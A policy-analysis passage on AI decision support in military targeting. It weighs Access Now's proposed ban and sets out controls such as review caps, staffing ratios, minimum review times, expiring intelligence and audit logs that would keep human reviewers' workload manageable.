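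Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* asks states to stop using AI tools, including language models, in military targeting, and to disclose how they use AI in hostilities. It asks companies to stop selling decision support for targeting. It also asks them to withhold decision software for non-lethal military purposes until genuine accountability and meaningful human control are possible. The statement appears to go further than Human Rights Watch's proposed moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions, since it could also stop software that only sorts images for an analyst.

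The signatories argue that no technical or procedural fix, including keeping a human in the loop, can currently prevent the harm. A ban would eliminate the large volume of machine-generated candidate targets, but it would also remove software that could catch human mistakes, for example by comparing old target files with public maps. It also would not end commanders' demand for targets, which strained planners in Kosovo long before they had such tools. The greatest obstacle is political, because the ban needs the consent of armed forces that credit AI with their recent speed.

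### Ways to control the pace

Short of a ban, a command can limit its reviewers' workload relative to their capacity, or change the incentives that make them hurry. Armed forces have adopted parts of these controls, usually for other reasons, and each has an obvious loophole.

| Control | Easiest way around it | Closest known practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on candidates per shift | Combine several buildings into one candidate, or call them urgent | The cut line on American target lists, which reflects how many targets a force can attack |
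| Staffing ratio | Count trainees or support staff as reviewers | Israel's larger targeting teams before the 2026 war, with no published ratio |
| Minimum review by type of target | Reclassify the target, as Talon Anvil reportedly did by citing self-defence | Rules that require several independent sources |
| Expiry date on intelligence | Change the date without checking anything | Pentagon warnings to recheck old files, which staff reportedly ignored |
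| Logs of review times and rejections | Leave a file open unread, or reject a few easy cases | No force has published such logs |
| Success measures other than target counts | Dismiss claims of civilian harm | An American corps's goal that counts rejected targets as decisions |

A cap limits the number of candidate targets sent for review. Twenty reviewers on an eight-hour shift have 9,600 minutes between them, enough to review 320 candidates for half an hour each. If the command wants them busy for no more than 70 per cent of the time, the limit suggested by the missile-control experiment, the cap falls to 224. Human Rights Watch asks states to keep the speed and scale of military AI within users' cognitive capacities, and a cap would set a numerical limit for doing so.

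A cap puts the military at a disadvantage because real targets go unexamined, even if the command raises the cut-off score to choose which candidates to leave out. A cap would also need an exception for emergencies, which should depend on something the enemy is doing, such as firing rockets. Otherwise, a commander could declare every target urgent.

A staffing ratio lets the number of candidate targets grow only as fast as the number of reviewers. At the Gaza pace that Elliott calculated, giving each target half an hour with a lawyer would take 18 lawyers on shift, compared with the estimated ten. The extra people need training and leave other jobs undone, and a force that bought Maven partly to save staff will not welcome the rule. The ratio must also cover the senior officers who approve identifications. If a command cannot find enough people, it has to accept fewer candidates, and the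 ratio then works like a cap.

Setting a minimum review time for each type of target keeps the average review from shrinking and still allows quick action against launchers. Suppose a team with 28,800 working minutes a day receives 200 military vehicles in the open, 300 buildings and 100 people whom the force wants to attack at home. If the minimum is five minutes for a vehicle, one hour for a building and two hours for a person, the reviews take 31,000 minutes. The team must postpone 37 buildings or 19 people a day, but the vehicles take only 1,000 minutes. The delay therefore falls mostly on targets unlikely to fire at anyone in the next hour.

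Requiring a minimum amount of evidence is better than requiring a minimum review time, because a reviewer can spend an hour on a file without opening a second source. Armed forces already have some evidence rules. Schmitt says that American practice sometimes requires several independent sources, and assumes that Israel's procedures require particular forms of verification for sensitive targets. But a command can relax these rules, as the Israeli army reportedly did with names from Lavender.

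An expiry date increases the workload because old targets return to the queue. If a target bank holds 3,000 files that lapse after 30 days, staff must recheck about 100 a day. At half an hour each, that would take a tenth of the same team's time. A bank of 10,000 would take more than a third. The force would therefore have a reason to keep a smaller, more current bank, although this would make its opening strike smaller. For this control to work, the software must block an expired target until someone adds new evidence, because staff can ignore a warning. An expiry date is the control most likely to have caught an outdated file like the one on the school in Minab, if whoever rechecked it had compared old images with new ones.

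An inspector could use logs to calculate the review load, though logs would not change it. Keeping them takes little staff time if the software records them automatically. Armed forces would resist publishing logs because they reveal how the forces operate and could become evidence in court. Logs would also help to settle disputes about what was feasible. An account of Israel's procedures in the legal journal JUSTICE describes legal advisers who verify facts as well as the lawfulness of an attack. A log might show how long those advisers spent on each target in October 2023, which the written procedure cannot establish. Rejection rates would mean little unless the inspector also planted known errors.

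Measuring success by something other than the number of targets hit reduces the demand for candidate targets before any reach a reviewer. A commander who reports each evening how many rockets the enemy fired that day has less reason to want a long list of targets. However, such measures respond slowly, and compiling them takes up analysts who could otherwise be looking for targets.

Civilian deaths are another possible measure. Shoker and Dorsey cite Airwars' record of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the war. That figure covers the war as a whole, so it does not give a rate for American strikes. A force that wanted its own rate would need independent audits of its strikes.
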